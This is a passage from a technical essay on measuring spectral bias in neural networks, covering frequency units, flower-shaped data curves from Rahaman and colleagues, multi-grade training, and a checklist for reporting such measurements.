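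Local segments do better here. A segment of the kind Zhang and colleagues use changes a typical pixel in a CIFAR-10 image by 4.6 levels from end to end. The function completes 4.6 cycles along the segment, which its 128 points easily resolve.

Training would probably never produce this function, but trained networks can show a similar conflict. In Zhang and colleagues' toy task, the spectrum of one network moved in opposite directions on the two lines, so measuring only one line would have led to opposite conclusions depending on which line was chosen.

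### Frequencies depend on the units of the input

The frequency of the cosine above depends on the scale of the pixel values, even though the function itself stays the same. It is 1 cycle per unit if pixel values run from 0 to 255, and 255 cycles per unit if they run from 0 to 1. Dividing the 0-to-1 values by a standard deviation of 0.25, roughly right for CIFAR-10, makes it about 64.

A cutoff is therefore meaningful only with its units. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues use a cutoff of 0.05 for standardised CIFAR-10 pixels, which corresponds to 0.2 cycles per unit for pixels from 0 to 1 and to 0.0008 for pixels from 0 to 255. Using 0.05 for pixels from 0 to 255 would set the cutoff about 64 times too high, and nearly everything would count as low-frequency.

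The widths of filters and kernels also have units. Xu and colleagues define $\delta$ as a variance, so it scales with the square of the pixel values. A filter with $\delta=3$ on the 0–1 scale needs $\delta\approx195{,}000$ on the 0–255 scale to have the same effect.

Resolution has a similar effect. Replacing each pixel with a block of 7 by 7 identical pixels doesn't change what a picture shows, but it multiplies the distance between any two pictures by 7 and divides every function frequency by 7. ImageNet pictures are 224 pixels wide, 7 times the 32 pixels of CIFAR-10, which is probably why a spacing of 7 units suits ImageNet and 1 unit suits CIFAR-10. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues apply the cutoff of 0.05 cycles per point to both datasets, which is 0.05 cycles per unit of distance for CIFAR-10 and 0.007 for ImageNet.

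Standardising also subtracts a mean, which moves the centre of any radial wave. The label waves of Rahaman and colleagues form rings around the all-black image, and those of Fridovich-Keil and colleagues around an average image, so the two are different functions even when their frequency is the same.

One way to avoid the problem is to place the cutoff where half of the target's variance lies below it, as Kiessling and Thor do. Multiplying all inputs by 255 then lowers the cutoff by the same factor and leaves their bias score unchanged. This method requires knowing the target's spectrum, which is hard to get for images. A simpler option is to count cycles per typical distance between two images. Along a typical path between two CIFAR-10 images, a wave at the cutoff completes 2.5 to 5 cycles, whatever the units of the inputs.

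### Slow in the plane, fast along the curve

Photographs take up almost none of the space of possible images. Researchers usually assume that photographs lie on or near a data manifold, a lower-dimensional surface that may curve through image space. A network then has one spectrum over the whole input space and another along the surface, and the two can differ greatly.

In their Experiment 5, Rahaman and colleagues study this with data on a closed curve in the plane,

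$$\gamma_L(z)=\left(1+\tfrac12\sin2\pi Lz\right)(\cos2\pi z,\ \sin2\pi z),\qquad 0\le z\le1.$$

For $L=0$ the curve is a circle. For larger $L$ it is a flower with $L$ petals, whose distance from the centre varies between 0.5 and 1.5. The target depends only on the position $z$ along the curve and is a sum of ten sines with equal amplitudes and frequencies 20, 40 and so on up to 200. The network receives the two coordinates of a point, not $z$. The target is the same function of $z$ for every $L$, and only the shape of the curve changes.

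They trained the network from Experiment 1 on 1,000 evenly spaced values of $z$ for 50,000 steps. Every 100 steps they took the DFT of the output along the curve, and they averaged the results over ten runs. As the number of petals rose from 0 to 4, then 10, then 16, the preference for low frequencies clearly weakened and the training error fell faster.

Experiment 6 turns this into classification. The target is a single sine with a frequency between 50 and 400, and the label is 1 wherever the sine exceeds 0.5. Networks trained with cross-entropy again reached higher accuracy on flowers with more petals, up to 20. The sine exceeds 0.5 for only a third of each cycle, so a network that always answers 0 scores about 67%. Accuracy was also measured on the training points. If there were 1,000 points, as in Experiment 5, a wave of frequency 400 had 2.5 points per cycle, so high accuracy at that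 frequency doesn't show that the network learned the wave between the points.

The petals help because a function that varies slowly over the plane can vary quickly along a winding curve. The wave $\sin(2\pi\cdot5|\mathbf x|)$ completes 5 cycles per unit of distance from the centre. A flower-shaped curve with 20 petals runs one unit outward and one unit back for each petal, so the wave completes 10 cycles per petal and 200 around the flower. On the circle, this wave is constant because $|\mathbf x|$ never changes. To get 200 cycles around the circle, a network needs waves of about 32 cycles per unit.

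### How the two frequencies are related

Rahaman and colleagues express the relation as

$$\mathbf l=J_\gamma(z)\,\mathbf k,$$

where $\mathbf k$ is the frequency vector in input space, $\mathbf l$ is the frequency along the data, and the Jacobian $J_\gamma(z)$ lists how fast each coordinate of the curve changes with $z$. In plain terms, one multiplies the wave's cycles per unit of distance by the distance the curve covers in the wave's direction per unit of $z$. A cyclist who crosses the same ridges twice as fast feels twice as many bumps per second.

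To derive this, one asks how much of frequency $l$ the wave $e^{i\mathbf k\cdot\gamma(z)}$ contains along the curve. The answer is

$$\int_0^1e^{i(\mathbf k\cdot\gamma(z)-lz)}\,dz.$$

Neighbouring contributions cancel wherever the exponent changes quickly. The remaining contributions come from points where $\mathbf k\cdot\gamma(z)$ and $lz$ grow at the same rate, which is the condition above. This high-frequency approximation applies point by point.

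The circle covers 6.3 units of distance per unit of $z$ everywhere. The 20-petal flower covers up to 63 on the sides of its petals, where a wave of about 3.2 cycles per unit of distance is enough to produce a frequency of 200 in $z$. At the inner end of each petal, the flower covers only 3.1 units of distance per unit of $z$, and the same frequency requires 64 cycles per unit of distance. However, only about 3% of the training points lie on stretches where the flower covers less distance per unit of $z$ than the circle does. For a straight line through image space, $J_\gamma$ is constant, and the relation reduces to the projection $\mathbf k\cdot\mathbf v$.

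The petals also lengthen the curve, from 6.3 units for the circle to about 41 for the 20-petal flower, so neighbouring training points are 6.5 times as far apart on average. A plain circle with 6.5 times the radius would be just as long without any winding, so part of the benefit may come from scaling up the inputs. Comparing the flower with this larger circle would separate the two effects. As a partial check, Rahaman and colleagues repeated Experiment 6 with nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label a point by a vote among the closest training points. These didn't consistently improve with more petals, so greater spacing doesn't help every kind of learner.

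Both experiments measured the fit on the training points. *Addressing Spectral Bias of Deep Neural Networks by Multi-Grade Deep Learning* (Fang and Xu, 2024) tested new points on the same kinds of curve, with frequencies twice as high. With ordinary training and amplitudes that rose with frequency, the relative squared error was 28% on the four-petal curve and 54% on the circle. For a second target, whose amplitudes varied along the curve, it was 0.023% on the petals and 1.0% on the circle. The error was therefore lower on the petals between the training points as well, although the learning rates also differed between some of these runs.

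Fang and Xu then trained the network in stages. Each stage is a shallow network that takes the features of the earlier, frozen stages as its input and fits the error they left. On the first target, this cut the error to 0.011% on four petals and 0.021% on the circle. Their reasoning starts from the identity

$$\cos(a\sin bx)=\sum_{n=-\infty}^{\infty}J_n(a)\cos(nbx),$$

where the $J_n(a)$ are fixed numbers known as Bessel functions. With $a=10$ and $b=2\pi$, the outer wave has 1.6 cycles per unit and the inner wave has 1, but the composition contains frequencies up to about 11. The early layers of a network can thus do for the later ones what the petals do for the whole network, by bending the data into a curve on which slow functions vary fast.

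There is little evidence that real images benefit in this way. In another experiment, Rahaman and colleagues gave random target values to two sets of inputs. One set was MNIST digits reconstructed by an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image to 64 numbers and rebuilds it. The other was random points on a flat 64-dimensional surface in the same 784-dimensional space. They present the result as a proof of concept that a curved surface makes such targets easier to fit. But two MNIST digits are typically about 10 units apart, compared with only about 3.3 for two of the random points. That greater distance would make the targets easier to fit on the digits even if their surface were flat.

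### Networks that agree on the data and differ elsewhere

In Experiment 6, Rahaman and colleagues also trained the same network twice on a wave of frequency 200 on the 20-petal flower, changing only the random starting weights. Both networks classified the points on the curve almost perfectly, but their predicted classes and confidence differed markedly in the rest of the plane, which shows how little the training data determined the function there.

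As in Experiment 1, adding a function that is zero at every training point doesn't change the training loss. For images, adding a multiple of $\cos(2\pi n(\mathbf x))-1$ to a logit doesn't change the prediction on any stored image, but it makes the logit oscillate rapidly along the lines between images.

Each of the two flower networks has a definite spectrum over any stated region of the plane, but the dataset or task determines a single spectrum only along the data. The labels in CIFAR-10 don't determine how a function behaves between images, so a claim that training on them produces functions with a certain spectrum there needs evidence from several trained networks. Spectral bias favours functions that vary slowly between data points, but there are many of these, and the starting weights influence which one training finds.

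The choice of region can also decide a comparison between methods. Rahaman and colleagues trained a network and nearest-neighbour classifiers on a flower-shaped curve, then computed their two-dimensional spectra over a square. The network's spectrum fell faster, and they concluded that it had learned a smoother function. But a nearest-neighbour vote is constant in patches and jumps between them, so its spectrum must fall slowly. Most of the square also lies away from the curve, where there are no labels to test either method against.

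In a further experiment on CIFAR-10, Rahaman and colleagues took pairs of images that a ResNet20 assigned to the same class, including images altered to fool it. They used an algorithm to bend the straight line between each pair so that the score for that class stayed high. For every pair they tried, the algorithm found a path that stayed in the class, and these paths were on average only 3% longer than the straight line. A straight line that crosses into another class and back is therefore weak evidence that the two images lie in separate regions.

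### What a careful study reports

- The domain comes first, meaning which inputs the measurement covers and how heavily each one counts. For paths, this includes how the experimenter chose them. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues acknowledge that straight blends leave the manifold of natural images, and suggest paths built with image generators as an alternative.
- A study should give the number of grid points and their spacing in input units, and repeat some measurements on a grid twice as fine. On the line from level 30 to level 90, going from 64 to 128 points would move the cosine's peak from 3 cycles to the correct 60.
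- The output needs naming too: logits or probabilities, for which classes, and whether any averaging over classes came before or after the transform. Opposite waves in two classes cancel if one averages first.
- Units include the pixel range, any mean and standard deviation, the image resolution, and whether frequencies are in cycles or radians. The typical distance between two images lets a reader convert the rest.
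- Any window or trend removal belongs in the methods section. It's most informative to show the spectrum with and without it, because the difference shows how much the end points contribute.
- Control functions should include one that oscillates and one that doesn't. The experimenter can add a small wave of known frequency to the trained network's own output and check that the peak appears at the right place and height. A straight ramp between the network's two end values should show no oscillation. Where possible, a second method should give the same answer, as in the one-dimensional test by Kiessling and Thor.
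- Variation across training seeds is separate from sampling error. The error bars of Fridovich-Keil and colleagues are standard errors over paths, so thousands of paths make them small even if retraining the network would shift the average. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) checks both sources of variation for the distance from an image to the nearest change of class. Repeating the random sampling ten times gave a standard deviation of 0.0007 around a mean of 0.0933. Across five training seeds on MNIST, the distances for one image varied less than the distances for different images under one seed, and the study then used a single seed for each CIFAR-10 model. That may be adequate close to the images, where labels constrain the function, but the two flower networks show that it can fail farther away.
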